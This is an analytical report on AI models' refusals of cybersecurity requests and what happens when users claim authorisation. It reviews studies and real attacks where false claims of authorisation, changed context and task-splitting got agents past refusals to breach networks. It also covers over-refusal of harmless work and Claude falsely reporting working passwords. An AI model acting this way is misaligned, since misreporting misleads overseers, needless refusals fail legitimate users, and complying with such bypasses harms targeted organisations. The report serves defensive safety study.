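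Both claims significantly increased refusals by Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus. Without a claim, Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 questions, and adding either claim made no significant difference.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, asking the models to extract the key information. With the supreme court claim, Llama's refusal rate on the English versions rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Apertus's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma almost never refused, with or without the claim.

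Claims may backfire because models treat them as bypass attempts. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a legal claim than after a well-known type of bypass attempt. This is some evidence against that explanation, since a real bypass attempt should trigger at least as many refusals as a claim treated like one. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the bypass attempt may have increased refusals on some questions and worked on others.

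The study tested small models that an office could run on its own computer, and the questions were harmless. It therefore shows that claiming to be a professional can make such models refuse to answer harmless questions, but not whether the same claim would help someone get harmful instructions.

A stated identity can also change the style of an answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models wrote answers about 45% longer on average when users stated an identity. The models included a caveat in 99.2% of safety answers to patients, 90.8% to anonymous users and 89.6% to researchers. The phrase search used on the student data counted misuse warnings as refusals, so if mentioning authorisation made the models add warnings, some of the extra "refusals" may have been helpful answers.

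### Agents with a scope and rules of engagement

Tests of agents suggest the opposite. Jones and colleagues gave eight agents web security tasks involving organisations in government, healthcare, electricity and transport. The researchers argue that AI should always refuse offensive work on these organisations' systems because a mistake could cause physical harm or serious disruption.

The tests had three tiers:

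- In the easy tier, the agents looked for flaws in bare practice pages that carried a real organisation's web address.
- In the medium tier, they tested pages that looked like part of the organisation's actual site.
- In the hard tier, they examined features of real sites and wrote a plan for testing them, without attacking anything.

All the instructions gave the agent the role of a security researcher. Those for the medium and hard tiers also included a scope (what the tester may examine) and rules of engagement (limits on what the tester may do), which professional penetration testers normally work under.

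The table shows how often each agent refused.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

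Most of the agents refused to test practice pages, where nobody could come to harm, but agreed to work on what looked like a power company's or a hospital's site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every easy task but none of the medium ones.

The role of security researcher alone was evidently not enough to get most agents to comply, since five of the eight refused at least 85% of the easy tasks. The scope and rules of engagement probably account for much of the change, as they were the reasons agents gave most often when asked why they had gone ahead.

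The models gave those explanations afterwards, though, and a model's account of its own behaviour may not reflect what influenced it. In the hard tier, 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that the instructions had never mentioned. The tiers also differed in the work requested, since the easy instructions called for full exploitation of any flaw, while the medium ones limited active testing to one part of the site and the hard ones called only for a plan. An experiment that added or removed only the scope would better isolate its effect.

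Jones and colleagues wanted the agents to look at the target, recognise a sensitive system and then refuse. The agents did this in only 18 of the 800 medium-tier runs. GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of those runs, but it refused 62 times in total, so it usually refused without checking first. GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused 21 times and checked first in three of those cases.

Counting the 18 cases as successes depends on the researchers' view that agents should never do this work. Hospitals and power companies hire penetration testers, and some would consider a well-scoped test a legitimate use of an agent. The result is still worrying because the agents had no evidence that the organisation had agreed to a test.

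*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found similar compliance in 400 runs with four models. When the instructions described the work as authorised testing, no refusal lasted beyond a single automated follow-up. Measuring how much the claim of authorisation mattered would require giving the models the same tasks without it.

The student and agent studies are not necessarily in conflict. The students mentioned their role in passing, while the agents received what looked like paperwork for a professional job. The agents were also newer models, and their instructions to carry out a task may have made them more likely to comply.

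*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests another way to reconcile the findings. It found that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, mainly changed how readily the model refused. They had smaller and less consistent effects on how well it told safe requests from unsafe ones. Users' claims may work similarly, making a model more or less likely to refuse without improving its judgement.

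### Does the user's occupation matter?

Chatbots also respond differently depending on the user's stated occupation when the request is openly illegal. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) turned Chinese and US court judgments into requests for help with crimes or with avoiding responsibility for them. They presented the requests as coming from people in 44 occupations in the Chinese version and 48 in the US version.

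GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 answered the Chinese requests, while GPT-4o and o3-mini answered the US ones. In all four cases, the models were slightly more likely to give illicit help to people in lower-prestige occupations, as in the legal study.

The effect was small. If the prestige scale runs from 0 to 100, as many such scales do, the published estimates imply that a 50-point gap would change the share of safe answers by about one to four percentage points. The researchers could detect an effect this small because they sent more than 120,000 requests to each model in each version.

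Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The model gave more illicit help to groups it portrayed there as less warm or less competent. The researchers suggest that stereotypes affect its answers, or that training meant to make models fair to disadvantaged groups has made them too accommodating. They found an association but did not test either explanation directly.

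The requests covered crime in general, from smuggling to illegal gambling, so the results may not apply to hacking. Stating an occupation is also different from claiming permission to attack a system. A security consultant's job might explain why they want to know how an attack works, but only the system's owner can authorise them to carry one out.

### Why a claim is weak evidence

An unverified claim to be a security professional would be weak evidence even for a perfectly consistent model, because attackers can make it as easily as anyone else. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how little the claim should raise the estimated probability that the user is a professional.

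Suppose that 95% of people who ask a certain security question are legitimate and 5% are attackers. Suppose also that 60% of the legitimate users say they have authorisation, and so do 50% of the attackers. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 people, the groups would be:

| | Claim authorisation | Make no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 570 | 380 | 950 |
| Attackers | 25 | 25 | 50 |
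| Share who are legitimate | 95.8% | 93.8% | 95.0% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result for those who make the claim:

P(legitimate | claim) = (0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05) ≈ 0.958

The claim raises the probability that the user is legitimate from 95% to about 95.8%. The increase depends on how much more often legitimate users make the claim than attackers do. Here, 60% of legitimate users and 50% of attackers make it, a ratio of 1.2, so the odds that the user is legitimate rise from 19:1 to 22.8:1.

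A change that small would rarely affect the right decision. Suppose a provider can only help or refuse, and helping one attacker does as much harm as helping 10 legitimate users does good. The odds that a user is legitimate are 19 to 1 without a claim of authorisation and 22.8 to 1 with one, so the provider should help in both cases. If the figure were 100 legitimate users instead of 10, it should refuse in both cases. The claim would change the decision only if the figure were between 19 and 22.8.

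The claim would also become less informative if it worked, because all the attackers would learn to make it. The people claiming authorisation would then include 570 legitimate users and 50 attackers, so only 91.9% would be legitimate, and the claim would become a slight reason for suspicion. Real attackers have claimed authorisation, as the next section describes, so a model that becomes warier after such a claim isn't necessarily making a mistake.

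A scope document looks more convincing than a one-line claim, but it has the same weakness, because an attacker can write one in a few minutes. When Jones and colleagues asked the agents to explain their behaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 requested documents proving authorisation, which the researchers point out would be easy to forge. Verified access is based on the idea that evidence is much stronger when attackers rarely have it.

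An admission of harmful intent is stronger evidence than a good explanation because legitimate users have little reason to make such an admission. Suppose one in 1,000 legitimate users says something that sounds like an admission, perhaps as a joke, and one in 20 attackers does. Only about 28% of the people who say it would then be legitimate, down from 95%. This supports OpenAI's decision to treat admissions and good explanations differently.

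### Judging the content of the request

If claims are such weak evidence, a model could ignore them and judge the requested task, as Linder and colleagues propose. They asked three leading models to collect stored passwords from a cloud account and erase the records of the activity. The models refused when the request opened with a malicious purpose, but complied when the same task had a different opening.

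The researchers worked with security experts to find properties that separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. The experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them while ignoring the stated purpose. They then looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the properties to tell them apart. They ended up with five properties, shown here with the experts' ratings of the cloud request.

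| Property | What it measures | Rating of the cloud request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
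| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Low |

These ratings are a good reason to refuse the request with either opening. Refusing the openly malicious version was reasonable, so the models' mistake was probably complying with the second one.

The properties can also separate requests that look alike. The experts compared a question about making a script run automatically on Windows with a similar one about software on a Cisco network device. Both questions fall in the same category under three established models of cyberattacks. The experts rated the Windows question as lower risk and more common in legitimate work, so a provider could reasonably answer it and refuse the Cisco one.

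How often defenders would be expected to make a request is a better guide than a claim, partly because the user can't change it by adding a sentence. If defenders rarely make a certain request, a larger share of the people making it may be attackers. If half of them are, then with the same figures as before, a claim of authorisation would raise the probability that a user is legitimate only from 50% to about 55%.

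The framework makes the choices explicit, but the provider still has to decide which combinations of ratings are acceptable and how much over-refusal to accept. Linder and colleagues give three example policies. The strictest allows only low-risk requests with at least a moderate defensive benefit. It would block a request to review an organisation's domain settings and suggest protections against forged email, because the experts rated that request as medium risk. The two looser policies would allow it.

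The researchers relied on experts to produce the ratings, whereas a chatbot would need an automatic system to rate each request as it arrived. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required, and their estimates of how often defenders make a request depended on where they had worked. The researchers suggest combining several experts' ratings and using real data to measure frequency. They have not shown that a model following the framework would make better decisions in practice.

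A more basic objection is that ignoring the user's purpose means treating a hired penetration tester and an intruder the same. Both would get an exploit under a loose policy, and neither would under a strict one. The researchers accept this drawback and suggest giving verified users more freedom. Their framework also doesn't solve the problem of tasks split into smaller parts.

A chatbot that ignored every stated purpose would also ignore users who say they intend harm. A provider could avoid this by letting a stated purpose make the chatbot stricter but never more permissive, roughly as OpenAI does.

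### Checking the target

An agent with internet access can also examine the system it has been told to test. Jones and colleagues want agents to do this before deciding whether to proceed, and to consider what they find along with the user's stated purpose.

The researchers divide targets into three groups. They say agents should always refuse offensive work on critical systems in the four sectors from their tests, and always allow it on obvious practice targets such as training exercises. For all other targets, the answer depends on context. The researchers acknowledge that most security work falls into this last group, so their rules leave most of the difficult decisions open.

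An agent that looked at the target would avoid some obvious mistakes. Most agents in the easy tier refused because of the target's web address, and seeing a bare practice page would give them less reason to do so. An agent could also notice when a supposed test system belonged to a real hospital.

But recognising a real system doesn't guarantee a refusal. The researchers cut off records of the medium and hard runs after the agent's first look at the site, then asked the same model whether the target was real or a test environment. In the hard tier, the models correctly identified real sites between 44% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 95% of the time, yet it never refused a hard task. Agents would need instructions to check whether a target is real and training to act on what they find.

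The check can also mislead an agent, because a user may control part of what the agent sees. In another version of the medium tests, the models recognised a real site as real at most 15% of the time.

Even an accurate check shows only what kind of system the target is and perhaps who owns it, not whether the owner has agreed to a test. A contractor hired by a bank and a criminal attacking it would send the agent to the same website, where it would find the same evidence.

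Always refusing work on critical systems avoids that question, but it would hurt organisations that badly need testing. A hospital's own security team would lose the agent's help, while an attacker could turn to a model without such limits. The rule also doesn't help a chatbot that can't reach the target. If the website owner asks how someone might get round a login limit and never names the site, the chatbot has nothing to check.

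## What happened when real attackers met refusals?

In the three best-known cases, attackers told Claude they were doing legitimate security work. Claude refused some of their requests, but this didn't stop the attacks. All three attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer, so when it complied, it could carry out part of a break-in itself.

### The Mexican government breach

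In late December 2025, someone began using Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli company that found records of the conversations, says the attacker had compromised nine agencies by mid-February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

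The attacker wanted Claude to find weaknesses in the networks, write code to exploit them and automate the theft. They claimed to be working on a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Claude warned early on that the requests looked malicious. It also objected when the attacker wanted to delete records of the activity, because a real bounty hunter would need those records for their report.

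The attacker then stopped arguing and changed the context Claude was working in. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the change carried over from one session to the next, so the attacker didn't have to overcome the same refusal each time. Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government computers.

Anthropic said that Claude still refused some requests during the attack. The company investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. It also said that it feeds examples of misuse back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, had new probes to disrupt such activity.

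The attacker probably needed fewer prompts to get past Claude's safeguards than the more than 1,000 reported in the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers*. Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts in the whole campaign, spread over 34 sessions in which Claude ran 5,317 commands. Most of the prompts were probably instructions for the attack, and the attacker may have needed only a few to overcome the first refusals.

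### Did OpenAI's models refuse?

Gambit says the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. The attacker asked, among other things, how to get further into the networks and how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's attempts to violate its usage policies, and that it had banned the accounts.

Both accounts could be true, although they seem to conflict. In the version of the statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI says its models refused "other attempts by the adversary." It doesn't claim that they refused everything the attacker asked, and those other attempts may not have concerned Mexico.

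Some of the work may also have looked harmless. Check Point Research describes an automated system that sent data from the hacked servers to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for analysis. The attacker then used the results to give Claude new tasks. Summarising server records is ordinary office work, so a model that refuses explicit requests for hacking advice could still help with this part of the attack.

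Some of the agencies deny that anyone broke in. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said its networks were unaffected. SC Media reports that the federal tax authority also dismissed the claim. A breached agency might deny it to avoid embarrassment, or because it hadn't noticed. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

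The recovered records are good evidence that Claude refused and then helped. The number of people involved is less clear. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group, while Check Point Research describes a single operator.

### The amateur with a stolen copy of Claude

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, provides the most detailed record of an attacker meeting refusals. The attacker had left his files on a server he broke into. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to the malware analysts who published the findings.

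The directory held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent agent, along with evidence that the attacker had breached at least 14 companies. He did most of the work through Claude. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that his instructions were often vague and that Claude filled in the technical detail.

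He presented the work as an authorised red-team exercise, a kind of penetration test. The logs contained only ten objections, nine from Claude and one from Codex, or fewer than one per 100 sessions. After an objection, he usually toned down the request and put more stress on his supposed authorisation.

OALABS Research calls the objections "policy violations", so the count could include provider blocks as well as refusals by the model. It probably leaves out partial answers. The attacker had also copied this installation of Claude from a software developer, and it still contained the developer's earlier sessions. If the total of 1,000 includes any of those, the true rate of objections to the attacker's requests was slightly higher.

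After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth. According to Help Net Security, both agents objected most often at this stage, and often recognised that a genuine red team would have no reason to sell what it found. The attacker already had the data by then, and he eventually got a list of ways to make money from it, including extortion.

According to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, Claude held to one refusal despite the attacker's efforts. He wanted data from the online accounts of a private individual and their family, and Claude said that authorised exercises don't target specific people.

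Here, as in Mexico, Claude objected when a request didn't fit the user's story. A bug bounty hunter has no need to destroy records, and a red team doesn't sell its client's data or target a family, so Claude could sometimes tell that no plausible permission would cover the request. The same reasoning would give Claude little cause to object to most of the attack, because red teams do break into company servers.

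The attacker doesn't seem to have made any money. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that he reached a machine with a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but encryption kept him from taking the coins.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have had trouble identifying him from account details alone, because he was using the developer's copy of Claude. But he revealed his identity when he asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it.

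### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the third case through its own monitoring in mid-September 2025. It believes the attackers, a group it calls GTG-1002, are sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

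The operators wanted Claude to find and exploit weaknesses, then search the stolen data for anything valuable. They said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity companies and were testing defences. They had also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, so Claude worked on each one without seeing the overall purpose.

Anthropic says the operators had to convince Claude to take part, but it doesn't say how many times Claude refused or describe any refusal. The case is therefore better evidence that a false identity can work than it is of how Claude behaves after refusing.

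Once Claude had agreed, it needed little supervision. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a human operator took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the next stage. An agent that wrongly accepts one request can do far more damage before it needs another than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

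Anthropic eventually detected the group because of the length and scale of its activity. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its automated filters for cyber misuse.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it didn't, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Investigators also need to check an agent's own account of what it achieved when that account is part of the evidence for a breach.

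Check Point Research notes that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would help others confirm the attack, and that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account for that reason. The Mexican case makes the account more plausible, since Gambit later recovered records of a similar operation, but the estimate of 80% to 90% still comes only from Anthropic.

Anthropic has since reported more cases like this. In September 2026, it said that criminals and state-backed hackers were increasingly using AI to run large parts of their attacks, often with humans overseeing them (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

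### Refusals in the OpenAI and Google reports

Google has described an attacker who got past a refusal by changing the stated purpose of the request. The attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that had already been compromised, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would be unsafe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. Google says the attacker kept using the same excuse for several weeks, including in requests about phishing.

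Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports more recent use of invented expert roles. In one case, a group that Google tracks as UNC2814 used such a role while looking for flaws in routers and other devices. Google says it disables malicious accounts, but it doesn't say whether Gemini refused any of these requests first, so it's unclear how much the invented role helped.

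OpenAI's recent examples mostly concern influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign targeting Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but it still helped the operation by editing the user's status reports.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more operations that got mixed responses:

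- One group asked for insulting comments about a Chinese dissident. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks, but the group also used it to edit images and process text for its campaign.
- Another group asked for a design for a system to monitor people's posts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and left out how to collect it for surveillance.

The second response is partial compliance, and it seems to have withheld the most harmful part. OpenAI banned both groups anyway.

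OpenAI has also reported online fraud by users who posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. It banned their accounts in February 2026, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). The operators of the fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and prompts they typed into ChatGPT.

OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), was more reassuring about hacking. The company said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities. It also said its models consistently refused clearly malicious requests. That may be true, but the attackers in the cases above usually claimed a legitimate purpose, and refusing openly malicious requests doesn't show that the models would refuse requests like theirs.

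### Why the published cases aren't typical

Investigators can use logs from hacked servers to learn how refusals fail, but not how often, because they rarely hear about attackers who give up after a refusal. If 1,000 people asked a chatbot to help with an attack and refusals made 950 of them give up, investigators could recover logs only from servers hacked by the other 50. Every refusal in those logs would be one that had failed, just as if refusals had never stopped anyone.

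Some successful attacks are also missing. Check Point Research says every operation in its 2026 review came to light because the attacker made a mistake or an AI company was monitoring its users. An attacker who avoids such mistakes and runs a model on their own computer might never appear in such a review.

Providers see more failed attempts, but they choose which ones to publish. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and are among the most notable. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is broader and covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. These are only some of the accounts it banned, and a user who stopped after one refusal might never have been banned.

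A provider usually sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. OpenAI could accurately report a refusal without knowing that the user then got the same help elsewhere.

The organisations that publish these cases have interests too. Anthropic and OpenAI want to show that they catch misuse, and Anthropic's GTG-1002 report also recommends AI to security teams. Check Point sells security products. The analyst who wrote the editor's note in the OALABS Research report argues against stricter refusals and says false alarms disrupt his own work. OALABS ran into several Claude policy violations while building a tool to read the attacker's logs.

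The accounts may still be true. The OALABS findings are probably the most reliable on refusals, because they are based on full session logs and the group had no AI model of its own to defend.

However, the models used in these attacks are now out of date. The amateur used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and the Mexican attack also predates the latest safeguards.

### What could the attackers have done without the chatbot?

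The three cases differ widely here. GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally run, and it relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. It could probably have attacked some of the same targets without Claude, but it would have needed more people or time.

The amateur's case is the best evidence that a chatbot can give someone abilities they lack. He left much of the technical work to Claude and still breached at least 14 companies. But Claude exploited publicly documented flaws, so an unskilled attacker with ready-made tools might have breached some of those companies without a chatbot.

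He may also have been unusually successful. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied prompt logs that attackers left behind and found that novices could create malicious tools but had limited success. Skilled users got much more out of the same kind of help. Talos's logs, like the others, come from attackers who made mistakes, so we can't tell from them what the average novice achieves.

The more relevant comparison for judging refusals is with the attacker's next-best model. If Claude had refused every request, the amateur could have tried another model. OALABS Research thinks a less restrictive one, such as the Chinese model Kimi, could probably have done the same work, though OALABS didn't test this. It also argues that stricter refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, since attackers can switch models.

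Some criminals already use less restrictive models for the riskiest work. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that sells a ready-made system for writing fraudulent emails. EvilTokens uses openly available Llama models to write the emails and an OpenAI model only to translate stolen messages, a task that looks innocent. The developers built this split into the product, so a customer may never see a refusal.

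Other attackers have little need to bypass refusals. The operators of Bissa Scanner, a system for breaking into large numbers of websites, used Claude to read and troubleshoot their code and to decide which victims were most valuable. Check Point Research counts more than 900 confirmed compromises and says no bypass was documented. Much of Claude's help was ordinary programming support, which a chatbot could have refused only if it recognised what the code was for.

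## Which safeguards work beyond the model's own refusal, and what do they cost?

Providers add safeguards around a chatbot because the model doesn't refuse every harmful request. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber bypasses, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. The model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products.

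Each added layer makes up for a different weakness.

| Layer | Weakness it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers, which can lead to a provider block | The model sometimes helps when it shouldn't | Delays and wrongly blocked work |
| Routing to a less capable model | A block leaves legitimate users with no answer | Weaker answers |
| Review across a conversation or account | Harmless-looking requests can add up to an attack | The provider has to keep and examine more data |
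| Suspension | An attacker can keep trying after each refusal | A mistake can cut off a whole organisation |
| Verified access | The text of a request doesn't establish who sent it | Identity checks, which some legitimate users can't pass |

Layered safeguards work best when they fail on different requests. If a filter caught 95% of the requests that Astra failed to refuse in those tests, about 0.4% of all requests would get through. The real share would probably be higher, because wording that makes a request look innocent may get it past both the model and the filter.

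### Filters on requests and answers

A filter can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. Checking the answer helps because a request that looks innocent can still lead to a harmful answer.

Anthropic uses a two-stage filter for Fable 5.1. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every exchange and flags exchanges that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the flagged exchanges, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the filter on harmful exchanges and automated attacks, giving extra weight to long agent tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

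The provider can't verify who is asking, so some of the filter's rules depend on something it can check. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which most users receive. This favors defenders, who usually have the source code, over attackers, who often don't. Anthropic accepts that the rule also blocks some people who examine compiled programs for good reasons.

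In July 2026, OpenAI described additional checks that cover ChatGPT, Codex and the API. A check can delay an answer even when nothing is wrong. If the answer doesn't appear, OpenAI suggests asking a narrower question about preventing or fixing the problem, without unnecessary exploit details. This leaves the user to reframe the request, which the model might otherwise have done. Someone whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked can contact support, but has to describe the task without including sensitive data.

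Standing instructions from the provider can also reduce harmful responses, with few added refusals of benign requests. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas, with its filters turned off. The model gave a harmful response about 5.3% of the time through the API with no instructions, and about 0.5% of the time with the instructions used on the Claude website. Refusals of benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. These figures cover far more than cybercrime, and developers who use the API have to write their own instructions.

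### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because malicious requests are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, 1% of them malicious, and its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would block 9,500 malicious requests and 19,800 legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
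|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

About two out of three blocks are mistakes. The filter is still useful because it cuts the malicious share of the requests the model answers from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. But a block on its own is poor evidence that the user did anything wrong. If only one in 1,000 requests were malicious, fewer than one block in 20 would be correct.

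Reducing false alarms improves these odds much more than catching the last few malicious requests, and adding a second filter is one way to reduce them. Suppose the first filter flags 99% of malicious requests and 10% of legitimate ones, which sends 108,900 requests to the second. If the second filter blocks 96% of the malicious requests it receives and 2% of the legitimate ones, the provider makes 9,504 correct blocks and 1,980 wrong ones. In practice the second filter would probably make more mistakes, because the legitimate requests that reach it are the ones that look most suspicious.

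A provider can also catch more malicious requests by accepting more false alarms. If it made the original filter strict enough to catch 99% of malicious requests, and false alarms rose to 5% of legitimate requests, it would stop 400 more malicious requests and wrongly block 29,700 more legitimate ones, or about 74 for each additional malicious request stopped. That might make sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in critical software, but not for one that can only write a crude phishing email.

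Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The later Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms, though its filters still interrupt legitimate work more often than those on Opus 5.

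False alarms affect some users more than others. At a 2% false alarm rate, someone who makes 50 security requests a day should expect one wrong block a day, while someone planning a holiday may never see one. Security workers probably face a rate above 2%, because their requests resemble attacks.

### Routing to a less capable model

When a filter blocks a request, the provider can pass it to a weaker model instead of returning nothing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, at launch, Fable 5 sent certain cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 does the same on most interfaces. Anthropic found that its tests of cyber ability triggered the filters throughout, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them.

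Routing keeps the newest abilities away from attackers, but it doesn't stop them from getting help. Axios says Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Yet when Anthropic examined Amazon's findings, it found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considers that routine defensive work, but many real attacks don't need anything more advanced. The amateur who breached 14 companies used Opus 4.5, an older model. Opus 4.8 therefore needs its own training and filters, and it can still refuse a request that Fable passes to it.

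An average can hide how often a filter interrupts legitimate security work. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, according to the security publication CSO. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that his routine work on incident response and detection was switched automatically during early testing. Both could be true, because if 3% of sessions involved security work, the filter could switch every one of them and still stay below 5%.

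### Outside tests of the filters

Outside testers have found Anthropic's current safeguards hard to get past, though not impossible. Anthropic arranged tests of Fable 5.1 by two companies and also published results from a third:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
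- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. It also tried 24 tasks involving known software flaws and got no working exploits.

The Trajectory Labs testers reported 11 possible failures, one of which Anthropic concluded was permitted security work. In the other ten, the testers had split tasks into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Six of those ten attempts produced no working exploit, but four succeeded with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results by themselves, but it didn't report testing this, so Fable's contribution is unclear.

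These tests are more informative than a model's refusal rate because they cover the filters as well as the model. But Anthropic summarised the results itself, and the testers had limited time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the earlier Fable 5 safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. That judgement covered both the new filter and the one that Amazon's researchers had already bypassed, so even strong safeguards can have gaps.

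### Reviewing and suspending accounts

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss an attack spread over many messages. Reviewing the whole account gives the provider more evidence. Suppose again that a filter wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests. An ordinary user who makes 100 requests would get about two flags and have about a one in 30,000 chance of getting ten or more. An attacker who spent half of those requests on obviously malicious work would get nearly 50.

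This calculation assumes that each false alarm is independent, but a penetration tester's requests all resemble attacks, so one false alarm makes another more likely. Account review can distinguish attackers from ordinary users fairly well, but it is much less reliable at distinguishing them from professionals who do the same things with permission.

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of high-risk users to look for abuse across conversations. For software built on its models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that enough suspicious activity can lead to a temporary loss of access while the company reviews it. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person after a human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal rather than wait for the seven-day restriction to end.

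OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' data. It applies extra filtering to these customers' individual requests, probably because it has less history to review. The filter may stop an answer after the user has already received part of it.

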